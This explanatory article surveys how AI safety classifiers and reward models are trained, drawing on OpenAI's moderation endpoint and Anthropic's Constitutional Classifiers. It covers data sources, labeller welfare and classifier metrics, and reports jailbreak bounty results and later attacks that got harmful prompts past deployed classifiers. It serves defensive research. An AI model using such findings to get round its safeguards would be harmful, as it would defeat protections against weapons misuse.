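# Can an AI system learn to avoid harm without harmful examples?

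## How safety classifiers and reward models learn what to avoid

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text and can produce both useful and harmful text. Developers limit the harmful text mainly by using a separate model to block dangerous requests and answers, and by training the assistant itself with a model that scores its replies. Nobody can write a rule for every case, so both safeguards learn from examples, which have usually included the kinds of text the model should avoid. Someone must then collect, store or create threats, abuse or instructions for crimes. This material can leak, distress the people who label it, or be illegal. Whether a developer can do without it depends on the safeguard, the kind of harm and the purpose of the examples.

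### Classifiers, red-team datasets and reward models

A refusal classifier is a model that reads a request or an answer and decides whether to block it. It usually gives the text a score, which is the estimated probability that the text is harmful, and the system blocks text that scores above a threshold set by the developer. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built two for Anthropic's Claude. The input classifier judges the user's request. The output classifier updates its score with each token (a word or piece of a word) of Claude's answer, so the system can stop the answer midway.

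In training, the developer gives the classifier a text labelled 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. The classifier produces a score p, and a loss function measures the error as −log p if the text is harmful and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless. An algorithm then adjusts the classifier's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over all the training texts. The classifier learns the boundary between harmful and harmless mainly from the labels. If every training text that mentions malware is labelled harmful, the word alone will be enough to trigger a block. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an openly released input classifier, describes this keyword shortcut as a common cause of wrongly blocked requests from journalists, teachers and security staff.

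A red-team dataset is a collection of attempts to make a model misbehave, often with the model's replies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early one. The researchers paid online workers to provoke Anthropic's models into helping with harmful goals or using toxic language. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The conversation continued from that reply, so it tended to become more harmful. The core dataset has 42,000 of these comparisons, plus 44,000 from separate conversations in which workers picked the more helpful reply. The researchers warned workers that they might see upsetting material and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task.

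A developer can use such comparisons to train a harm reward model, which scores behaviour for harmfulness so that another model can be trained to score well. Bai and colleagues called theirs a preference model. It gives each reply a score, and when two scores differ by Δ, it predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring reply with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes replies, receives their scores as rewards and becomes more likely to write replies that score higher.

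What a preference model learns depends heavily on which comparisons it is trained on. Bai and colleagues found that a model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance on the harmlessness comparisons, and the reverse also held. This makes sense because the most helpful reply to somebody planning a bank robbery is also the most harmful one. The labels also reflect the judgement of whoever made them, and the company's own researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

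### Where the training signal can come from

Recorded harm is the most direct source of harmful examples. A developer gathers items that people or deployed systems have produced, and annotators label them. *HaloGuard 1.0* compares guard models and puts Llama Guard and WildGuard, two widely used open classifiers, in this group. The harmful items already existed, and the developer adds a stored copy. Supply is a growing problem, though, because safety training makes violations rarer and so leaves less material for the next classifier, as Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI likewise calls conversations that raise concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking "extremely rare".

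A developer can instead have a model write the harmful examples. Sharma and colleagues gave a constitution, a list of written rules saying what content is permitted and what is forbidden, to a helpful-only model, one trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They had it write requests and then both harmful and harmless answers. This method creates new harmful content, which is "synthetic" only in the sense that no person wrote it. *UniGuard* (2026), a paper on another guard model, says that safety training data "necessarily contains" harmful content. The researchers used an uncensored model to produce theirs, and they advise handling it carefully and controlling access where needed. Red-team datasets fall between recorded and generated harm, since a model wrote the replies but a person provoked them.

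Counterfactual pairs are two nearly identical items, one harmful and one harmless, that differ in the feature that decides the label. For *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a guard model for AI agents, the developers had 74 open-source language models write pairs of risky and benign items in similar wording. Pairing helps a model learn more from each harmful example, but the harmful examples still have to be created.

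A safety classifier can learn without examples of the actual harm by training on a proxy task, a lawful, harmless task whose skills carry over to detecting that harm. *Detecting sexually explicit content* (2024), part of work towards a detector for child abuse images, notes that some concepts transfer from models trained on adult pornography but expresses doubt that this gives the full picture. Tests can also use substitutes. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) examines ways to stop image generators from producing abuse images, and its experiments use pictures of children wearing glasses instead. Neither approach creates abuse images, but both rely on the added assumption that success on the substitute predicts success on the real task.

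Description-only training goes further, teaching a model from a written account of what is forbidden, without examples labelled by people. The simplest related method involves no training. The developer puts the instructions in a language model's prompt and asks it to judge the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on requests for help with cyberattacks and compared it with trained probes, which are small classifiers that read the internal activations of the model they protect. The best probes did about as well as the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, using a fraction of the compute. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference. At a setting meant to flag at most 5% of benign sessions, its trained probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages,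 while Kimi K3, a language model that read the text, caught 72.7%.

A description alone creates no harmful item, but a system can easily use both descriptions and harmful examples. Alfano and colleagues, for instance, took all their training labels from a language model that worked through a fixed set of policy questions. The written policy replaced the human labellers, but the sessions under review still contained real assistance with attacks.

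The last option, which also requires no harmful examples for training, is to use only safe ones and flag whatever lies far from them. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses about 40,000 ordinary prompts as the safe examples.

### Where the harm sits

Whether a harmful item exists matters more for some kinds of harm than for others. An image of child sexual abuse is harmful in itself because it records a crime against a child, and every copy harms the child further. Possession is illegal for almost everyone, and *Detecting sexually explicit content* explains that only authorised agencies can obtain such images, whether for training or for evaluation. Using a model to generate the images does not by itself avoid the problem.

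A recipe for a weapon is harmful if it works, so Sharma and colleagues graded their classifiers' failures by comparing each answer that got through with a list of the technical details a useful answer would contain. They reason that instructions must be accurate and specific to help a non-expert, who cannot check them. In principle, a classifier could therefore learn from recipes that look right but would fail, though there is no equivalent for abuse images.

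A request for a dangerous recipe is mostly harmless because it gives the reader no new ability. Thousands of such requests are far less dangerous than one good answer. An input classifier, such as *HaloGuard 1.0*, can therefore be trained on much less hazardous data than an output classifier, which has to recognise the answers.

Context can also decide the label, so two examples of the same technique can be labelled differently. Alfano and colleagues split each conversation into short passages and labelled harmful requests separately from harmful assistance, so that a refusal after a malicious request counts as safe. They always labelled purely defensive work, such as writing patches, as harmless and credential theft as harmful. They labelled network scanning and penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a system to find its weaknesses, as harmful only when the purpose was malicious.

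### Training, testing and the model underneath

A developer who says that a safeguard needs no harmful data may mean only that none was used to train it. The prompted Gemini classifiers learned from no labelled attacks, but Kramár and colleagues still needed attacks to test how many the classifiers missed. Their data plan includes short attacks in the training, validation and test sets, with no prompt in more than one set. Attacks inside long documents, known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) and attacks from automated red teaming appear only in the test set.

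Developers keep such material back because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. A classifier that has learned one generator's style may do well on more text from that generator but poorly on what real users write. Deshpande and colleagues therefore left the original test sets unchanged when they replaced the violating examples in their training data with generated ones. Even a developer who generates all the training data will want some real violations for the test, and the number depends on how precise the results need to be.

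Harmful text may also have been in the pretraining data of the model a safeguard is built on. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) describes Llama Guard as a version of Meta's general-purpose Llama 2 further trained on a list of risks. Ganguly and colleagues fitted their detector without harmful examples, but it uses three ready-made language encoders to measure the distance between texts. Their claim covers only the fitting of the detector, so the encoders may have been trained on harmful text.

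### Measuring a classifier

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful items it misses. Across seven public test sets, the smaller version of HaloGuard averaged a false positive rate of 4.3% and a false negative rate of 9.5%. Raising the threshold for flagging an item lowers the first rate and increases the second, so neither figure means much alone.

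AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of harmful items caught against the share of harmless items flagged as the threshold moves. As Google's *ROC and AUC* explains, the area is the chance that the detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector with a good AUROC can still flag too much harmless text to be usable. In tests by Ganguly and colleagues on toxic online comments, an existing guard model, DuoGuard, reached 0.88, but at the threshold that caught 95% of the toxic comments, it also flagged 67% of the safe text.

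None of these measures takes account of how rare harm is. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A million requests then contain 100 harmful ones, of which the classifier flags 95. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of roughly 1,095 flags are right, or about 9%. In general, if r is the share of harmful requests, the share of correct flags, known as precision, is

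precision = r × (1 − FNR) / [r × (1 − FNR) + (1 − r) × FPR],

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, the same classifier would have a precision of 99.9%.

Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) give a parallel example in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*. If 1 item in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, its precision is 47.4%. Measured detectors can have far lower precision. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that raised about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. When 0.1% were attacks, its estimated precision was 0.4%.

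In the worked example, catching every harmful request would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate by 90% would raise it to 49%. Companies have made large gains in reducing false positives. Sharma and colleagues reported that their classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real Claude traffic, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) brought the flag rate of a later system down to 0.05%. That is still 500 flags per million requests, and if harmful requests were as rare as in the example, at most 100 of those flags could be correct.

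Harmless examples, especially those close to the boundary with harmful ones, do much to reduce false alarms, and they are safe to collect. Sharma and colleagues consider a written list of permitted topics essential for limiting needless refusals, and they bought their benign text from contractors instead of taking it from users' conversations.

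## OpenAI's moderation classifier: learning from collected harm

In 2022 OpenAI released the Moderation endpoint, a classifier that companies building on its language models could use to screen text. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company built it. As was usual at the time, people labelled recorded text and the classifier learned from those labelled examples. OpenAI later built models that read a written policy instead. The 2022 paper is still valuable because it measures how much each kind of data contributed.

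### Categories and labels

The classifier gives each text eight scores. Five cover sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and three cover severe subcategories: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats, and extremely graphic violence. The definitions also list similar but harmless content, such as sex education or a hateful remark quoted in order to comment on it. Some choices were unavoidably crude, such as counting "I will kill you" as violence although it may be unobjectionable in a novel.

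Vague instructions forced labellers to use their own judgement, and the inconsistent labels that resulted hindered the model's training. The researchers held regular sessions on ambiguous cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards. They found that auditing labels at random was nearly useless, because harmful texts are so rare that a labeller who marked everything as harmless would agree with the auditor almost every time. Instead, for each category, auditors checked ten texts that labellers had marked as harmful and ten to which the model gave a probability of harm above 50%.

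To find remaining mistakes, the team split the training data in two, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. Auditors then checked a sample of the texts where the model's prediction differed from the label. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, people relabelled all the texts with such differences.

### Finding rare harm in live traffic

Only 0.04% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled included self-harm, and 0.017% included hateful threats. At those rates, a labeller would have to read about 2,500 random prompts to find one case of self-harm and almost 6,000 to find one hateful threat.

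Markov and colleagues used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the texts that people label next. They took a large random sample of text from customers' real use of the models, masked personal information, and had the classifier score each text. They then sent labellers a mixture of random texts, texts with high scores, and texts with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. They used the new labels to train the next version of the classifier.

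The researchers compared active learning with random sampling. Both runs started from 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the current model scored 500,000 production texts and the team chose about 2,000 of them for labelling. Around 40% of the texts chosen by active learning were harmful in some way, against 3.4% of the random ones. Hateful threats appeared in 0.67% of the actively chosen texts, against 0.03% of the random ones. A batch of 2,000 would therefore contain about 13 hateful threats instead of one or none, and 37 cases of self-harm instead of two. The classifier also improved more in every category when trained on the actively chosen texts.

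Active learning needs a working classifier to start from, but the team could find few public examples of self-harm or graphic violence to train one on. They supplemented these with text written by GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. A program wrote the prompts by filling in a template with random details, such as the type of self-harm, the narrator's age, the kind of text and the quality of the writing. For categories still short of examples after several rounds, the researchers showed GPT-3 real harmful texts and asked for more like them.

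### What each source of data added

To measure what each source of data contributed, the researchers trained three versions of the classifier. The first learned from about 90,000 public examples from academic datasets and web pages. The second added 69,000 synthetic examples, and the third added a further 60,000 labelled texts from production traffic. The researchers tested all three on other production traffic, using the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure summarizes how precise a classifier's flags are as it catches more of the harmful texts. A perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores the share of texts that are harmful, so unlike AUROC, the measure reflects how rare harmful texts are.

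| Category | Public data | Plus synthetic | Plus production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

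Averaged over the eight categories, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.46 with the synthetic examples and to 0.71 when the production texts were added. The difference was clearest for self-harm, where the classifier was almost useless until it learned from real cases. For sexual content involving minors, however, the synthetic examples raised the score more than the production texts did. The team did not report a version with production texts but no synthetic examples, so the table does not show whether the synthetic examples were still needed once the production texts were added.

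Production traffic improved the classifier even without labels. In another run, the researchers added 100,000 unlabelled production texts to the public data. They trained an extra component to identify each text's source from the classifier's internal representation, and trained the classifier to make this difficult. The average score rose from 0.38 to 0.53, a larger gain than the labelled synthetic examples had produced. Since about 97% of randomly sampled traffic was harmless, this suggests that the first classifier performed poorly partly because its training data included no ordinary traffic.

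The classifier also learned false associations from the public data. It gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" sign, probably because many of the hateful examples in academic datasets were tweets, and it rated the phrase "black women" as hateful. To correct this, the team created counterfactual pairs from templates that attached insulting descriptions either to groups of people or to objects such as a black blanket. The classifier could then learn that neither a group's name nor an insult is enough by itself to make text hateful.

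The researchers also generated twice as much text as they had labelled, and assumed that each item was harmful or harmless according to what the prompt had requested. Adding this unchecked text made the classifier worse. They suspect that wrong labels were the cause, and note that earlier studies reporting benefits from such text had very little labelled data to start with.

### The people who read the text

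Active learning saved labelling time by selecting texts of which two in five were harmful, instead of one in thirty, but this also meant that more of what labellers read was harmful. Markov and colleagues write that counsellors vetted the labellers before they opted in, that OpenAI's data vendors offered them mental health resources, and that the labellers could leave at any point.

In a TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) found that OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing company with staff in Kenya, from November 2021. Some described child sexual abuse, murder, torture or suicide in graphic detail. About three dozen workers labelled the passages for take-home pay of roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Three workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift.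 All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions of a scene from the text. They considered the counselling rare and unhelpful.

Sama disputed much of this. It put the quota at 70 passages and the pay at $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, and said workers could see licensed therapists individually at any time. It added that the $12.50 also covered overheads and other staff. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that their exposure to explicit material was limited.

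Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. It said the reason was a separate OpenAI project to collect images, some of them in illegal categories. OpenAI said it had never intended to collect images of child sexual abuse. Managers told some employees that the reason was TIME's recent story on Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid tasks and others lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the work had been a way to support their families.

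Perrigo supported the pay figures with payslips and internal documents, but the evidence on health is the testimony of four people. OpenAI confirmed that Sama's workers had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic text that it later built into ChatGPT. It is unclear how much of their labelling went into the Moderation endpoint, as the 2022 paper refers only to "data vendors". The earlier Facebook investigation led to a lawsuit against Facebook in Kenya and a successful vote by workers to unionise, according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*.

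### Public red-team datasets

OpenAI kept its production texts private, so outside researchers needed another supply of harmful conversations. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one that Anthropic published. The dataset contains 38,961 attacks by 324 online workers in the United States. It is part of the same programme as the comparisons that Bai and colleagues used for their preference model. Workers wrote down a plan of attack before each conversation and rated the attempt from 0 to 4 afterwards. By their own ratings, they succeeded about 35% of the time.

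The workers could choose their topics and were encouraged to stay within what they could tolerate. A smaller group later reviewed some of the conversations for at least $20 an hour. These reviewers could preview a text and skip it, and in a survey their average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 out of 4. They reported far less distress than the Kenyan workers described, but the average comes from 49 voluntary responses by 15 people.

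Such a dataset records what paid workers think of trying, which may differ from what malicious users do. About 50 people produced 80% of the attacks, and some reused a template for insults to earn more per hour. None of the attacks asked for harmful code. The researchers were also unsure whether the workers knew enough to judge how harmful an answer about bomb-making was. When three reviewers and one of the researchers rated the same conversations, their agreement on which attacks had succeeded was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement.

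Ganguli and colleagues listed their reasons for and against publishing the attacks. Other researchers could use them to build classifiers and study how models fail, and few could afford to collect their own, since payments to workers alone came to at least $60,000. But somebody could train a deliberately harmful model on the data, much as an independent researcher had recently trained GPT-4chan on toxic forum posts. The data might also distress readers or reveal weaknesses in deployed systems. The team removed conversations that appeared to contain personal information and decided that the benefits outweighed the risks, but regretted having no neutral forum in which to discuss the decision.

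The publication of Anthropic's dataset soon led to more harmful text. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took its opening questions mainly from that dataset and used Alpaca-7B, a small open model, to write several answers to each. The larger version of *BeaverTails* has 16,851 questions and 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs. More than 70 workers gave these pairs 333,963 labels across 14 categories of harm, and 55% of the labels were "unsafe". The workers also ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so a developer can train one model to reward useful answers and another to penalize harmful ones.

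In a test on the smaller version, GPT-4 rated the answers of Alpaca-7B trained with these two scores as more harmless than the original's in 83% of comparisons. Ji and colleagues published the data to support others' safety research, under a licence that forbids commercial use. They acknowledged that the same labels could be used to train a harmful assistant.

### Do collected examples transfer to real conversations?

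The best-known evidence for using recorded data comes from *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers sampled 10,166 opening messages that people had sent to a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot. About 7% were toxic. They trained the same small language model on each of six older toxicity datasets, on all six combined, and on half of the new messages. They tested every version on the other half using F1, a score that is high only when a model catches most of the toxic messages and most of the messages it flags are toxic.

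The version trained on real chatbot messages reached an F1 of 72.1, compared with 42.7 for the version trained on the six older datasets combined and 51.6 for the best of those datasets alone. The gap was larger for jailbreaks, where the version trained on real messages caught 84% and the version trained on the combined datasets caught 5%. The older datasets came largely from social media, where people state their views directly, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, and can phrase a harmful request politely.

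Part of that advantage came from the labels. The same four researchers labelled the winning version's training data and the test, while the older datasets used other definitions of toxicity. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on adapting safeguards to new policies, found that ToxicChat's separate labels for toxicity and jailbreaking do not convert neatly into a single verdict of safe or unsafe. A jailbreak attempt that the chatbot refuses is a typical source of disagreement.

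OpenAI's classifier also did poorly on ToxicChat, catching only 11.7% of the toxic messages, although 84% of its flags were correct. This weakens any simple case for recorded data, because the classifier had learned from live traffic. However, that traffic came from a different service and often consisted of long prompts with worked examples. A stricter threshold may also explain some of the misses, since Lin and colleagues found that moderation services' scores ranked messages fairly well even where their default cut-offs failed.

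Recent classifiers still have trouble with real conversations. In *RealGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 scores 99.5 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 handwritten harmful prompts, but 54.0 on ToxicChat. Its successor, Llama Guard 4, scores 98.5 and 51.2. The handwritten set exaggerates the contrast because it has no harmless prompts and so doesn't penalize false alarms.

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested moderation systems on 68 publicly reported conversations in which a deployed chatbot had misbehaved. OpenAI's moderation service caught 8. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model given written descriptions of the hazards but no examples, caught 61, with five false alarms on corrected versions of the conversations. The comparison favoured GPT-4o, because the researchers, who work for an AI testing company, had derived the descriptions from the same incidents. More than a third of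 the incidents involved misinformation, which ordinary moderation tools are not designed to detect. Still, the result shows that a model can recognise failures in real use from descriptions alone.

A broader test suggests that the main problem is a mismatch between training and use. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher when the training data included other items from the test datasets than when it included none. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features were shortcuts tied to particular datasets. Recorded data can therefore mislead a developer too, if it comes from somewhere other than the service the classifier will protect.

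Developers now often combine real and generated data. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) uses generated data to supplement categories where examples are scarce, legally restricted or unsafe for people to write. *HaloGuard 1.0* copies the style of real prompts because generated ones tend to look too clean.

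## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: generating harmful examples from written rules

OpenAI used generated text to fill gaps in a collection of real examples. In 2025 Anthropic built classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and language models generated the harmful training examples from written rules. The classifiers were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that draw detailed answers to nearly every dangerous question in a field. Sharma and colleagues focused on these jailbreaks because an untrained person would need reliable help with many separate steps to build such a weapon.

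### From rules to training data

The constitution describes both harmful and harmless content. In the chemical weapons version, the harmful content covers obtaining, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading the controls on their sale. The harmless content covers ordinary chemistry, such as cleaning products and school experiments; everyday tasks, such as gardening advice; and harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as phishing scams and fake IDs. This last group counts as harmless because the classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons content.

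A helpful-only model writes requests that cover all these categories, and writes harmful and harmless answers to each request. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, so a second language model removes the refusals. Otherwise the classifier would learn from refusals labelled as harmful.

The researchers then augment the data by turning each text into many variants. Programs and language models translate it, paraphrase it, vary the developer's standing instructions around it and rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks, often combining several of these changes. Each variant keeps the original's label because its meaning is the same. The researchers then add a pool of harmless text from contractors. *HaloGuard 1.0* also generates its data from a constitution, but it classifies only requests, whereas Anthropic also needed harmful answers.

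For an early version, the researchers also had a helpful-only model invent new attacks from descriptions of known ones. These attacks, together with a similar number of harmless questions on the same topics, generally made up less than 2% of the training samples. The researchers left both out of a later version because the "benign" questions were too close to the harmful categories and made the labels less reliable.

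### Scoring an unfinished answer

The output classifier has to judge an answer while Claude is still writing it, but each training label applies to a whole text. The researchers therefore train it to predict, from every prefix, whether the complete text will be harmful. For a text of T tokens, t₁ to t_T, with label y, the loss is

L = λ × L_next + Σ BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁ … t_k)), summed over k from 1 to T.

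BCE is binary cross-entropy, the classifier loss introduced earlier. L_next is the usual loss for predicting the next token. It helps preserve the model's general language ability, and λ sets its weight.

A harmful text often begins harmlessly, but this loss gives its opening the same label as its ending. The best score for an opening is therefore the share of texts starting with it that turn out to be harmful. If one in five of those texts is harmful, the classifier should score the opening 0.2 and raise or lower the score as more text arrives.

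In use, the first score above the threshold stops the answer for good, so the highest score so far matters more than the latest one. Training moves gradually from one to the other. If s_k is the score at token k, the prediction is

p = (1 − ω) × s_k + ω × max(s₁, …, s_k),

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then affects the update.

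An answer could still reveal something dangerous before the output classifier stops it. To test this, the researchers took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts and cut off each blocked answer where the classifier would have stopped it. The visible part was already harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts.

### Two versions and two kinds of test

The best-known result comes from a test of a prototype that was built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and guarded the same model. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. They had to get the model to answer ten questions about weapons, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unguarded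 model gave, the best participant succeeded on six questions across all their reports.

The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict for ordinary use. The test therefore showed that classifiers trained on generated text could resist determined attackers, but not that they could do so in a usable product. One attacker's apparent success came from a software error outside the classifiers, which let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

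The researchers then replayed a sample of the participants' prompts. Claude with only its usual safety training gave a harmful answer to about 14% of them. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The 14% figure was low because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards.

The improved version was a different system that used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, learned from the chemical weapons constitution and guarded a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In automated tests on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, it reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's announcement of the classifiers (2025). The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. The 0.38-point rise in refusals mentioned earlier was about 19 of the 5,000 real conversations sampled, and was not statistically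 significant.

People who discuss chemistry would notice the classifiers more than other users would. In a sample of 1,000 real chatbot conversations about chemistry, Claude refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, compared with 1.5% of those in MMLU, a more general exam. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes.

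In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Four got answers to all eight questions, and one of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Participants had some advantages over real attackers, including automatic grading of each answer and classifiers that stayed the same all week. Still, the result shows why the prototype's record should not be assumed to hold for later versions.

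### What the rules and the examples contributed

Robustness was more than 40% higher with the harmless rules than without them, even though the researchers kept the contractors' harmless text when they removed the rules. Harmless examples help to catch attacks because the researchers set each classifier's threshold to limit false alarms. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold, so it misses more attacks. Removing any one of the three harmless groups also reduced performance, especially for the output classifier.

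Classifiers trained on larger parts of the dataset caught substantially more attacks at the same false positive rate. Using more kinds of augmentation, such as translation and paraphrasing, also generally helped, in an experiment that used only a quarter of the training text. Developers can therefore get more from each harmful answer by rewriting it, although each new version is another harmful text.

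Sharma and colleagues also compared the trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet given instructions in a prompt. They tried instructions alone, instructions to reason first, and instructions with 32 training examples. The trained classifiers resisted attacks best, although they used a smaller model. This suggests they learned something from their training examples that the prompts did not provide. However, the published prompt for the instructions-only version describes chemical weapons content in general terms and leaves out the constitution's detailed lists, so the comparison does not show whether a model could have done as well if its prompt had included the full rules.

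### The 2026 successor

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a system that changed how the classifiers work but still relied on the 2025 method for its training data. The main change was to judge the request and answer together, because an answer can look harmless on its own. An exchange classifier first checks the request, then keeps checking the answer in that context.

Running a larger model over every answer takes more compute, so the researchers added a lightweight first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to the main classifier. In the final system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first stage is a probe that passes on about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, the system combines the probe's raw score, weighted 0.55, with that of a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, weighted 0.45.

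Probes have the same difficulty with harmless openings as the earlier output classifier. The researchers average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word cannot trigger a block, and then weight the loss at each position. If z_k is the averaged score at token k, its weight is

w_k = exp(z_k / τ) / Σ exp(z_j / τ), summed over all the scored positions j,

where τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Positions where the probe sees no harm count for little, so it can rate a harmless opening as harmless without a large penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless text gets a high weight.

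In their probe experiments, the researchers also replaced the generated data's yes-or-no labels with soft labels, probabilities assigned by another trained classifier, but the original labels worked about as well. Using more than about a quarter of the training exchanges did not improve the probe. In 2025, larger classifiers had benefited from more data, so the amount of harmful text a developer needs seems to depend on the type of classifier.

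The researchers paid people to attack each stage of the design. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative compute | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
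| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

An estimated 1,736 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak of the final system. The clearest gain is in efficiency, as Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports only about 1% extra compute. The gain in robustness is less certain. At the rate found for the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would uncover about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none.

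The fall in refusals is also smaller than the 87% Anthropic reports, which comes from comparing the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38-point increase from 2025. The researchers' own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

Experts outside the bounty programme did better than its paid participants, finding universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system with automated tools and considerable effort. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) later reported an attack that got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the latest deployed classifier, depending on which of three Claude models it targeted. The attack reduced the models' performance by less than 5%. Earlier attacks had often reduced performance more. Two that Cunningham and colleagues measured lowered Claude Opus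 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%.

### Changing the safeguard after release

One advantage of written rules is that a developer can revise them and generate new data. Anthropic revised its rules in 2026. In June it launched Claude Fable 5 with deliberately cautious safeguards, which passed flagged requests to a less capable model. Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026), but Constantin reported that they affected almost every question about biology (*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

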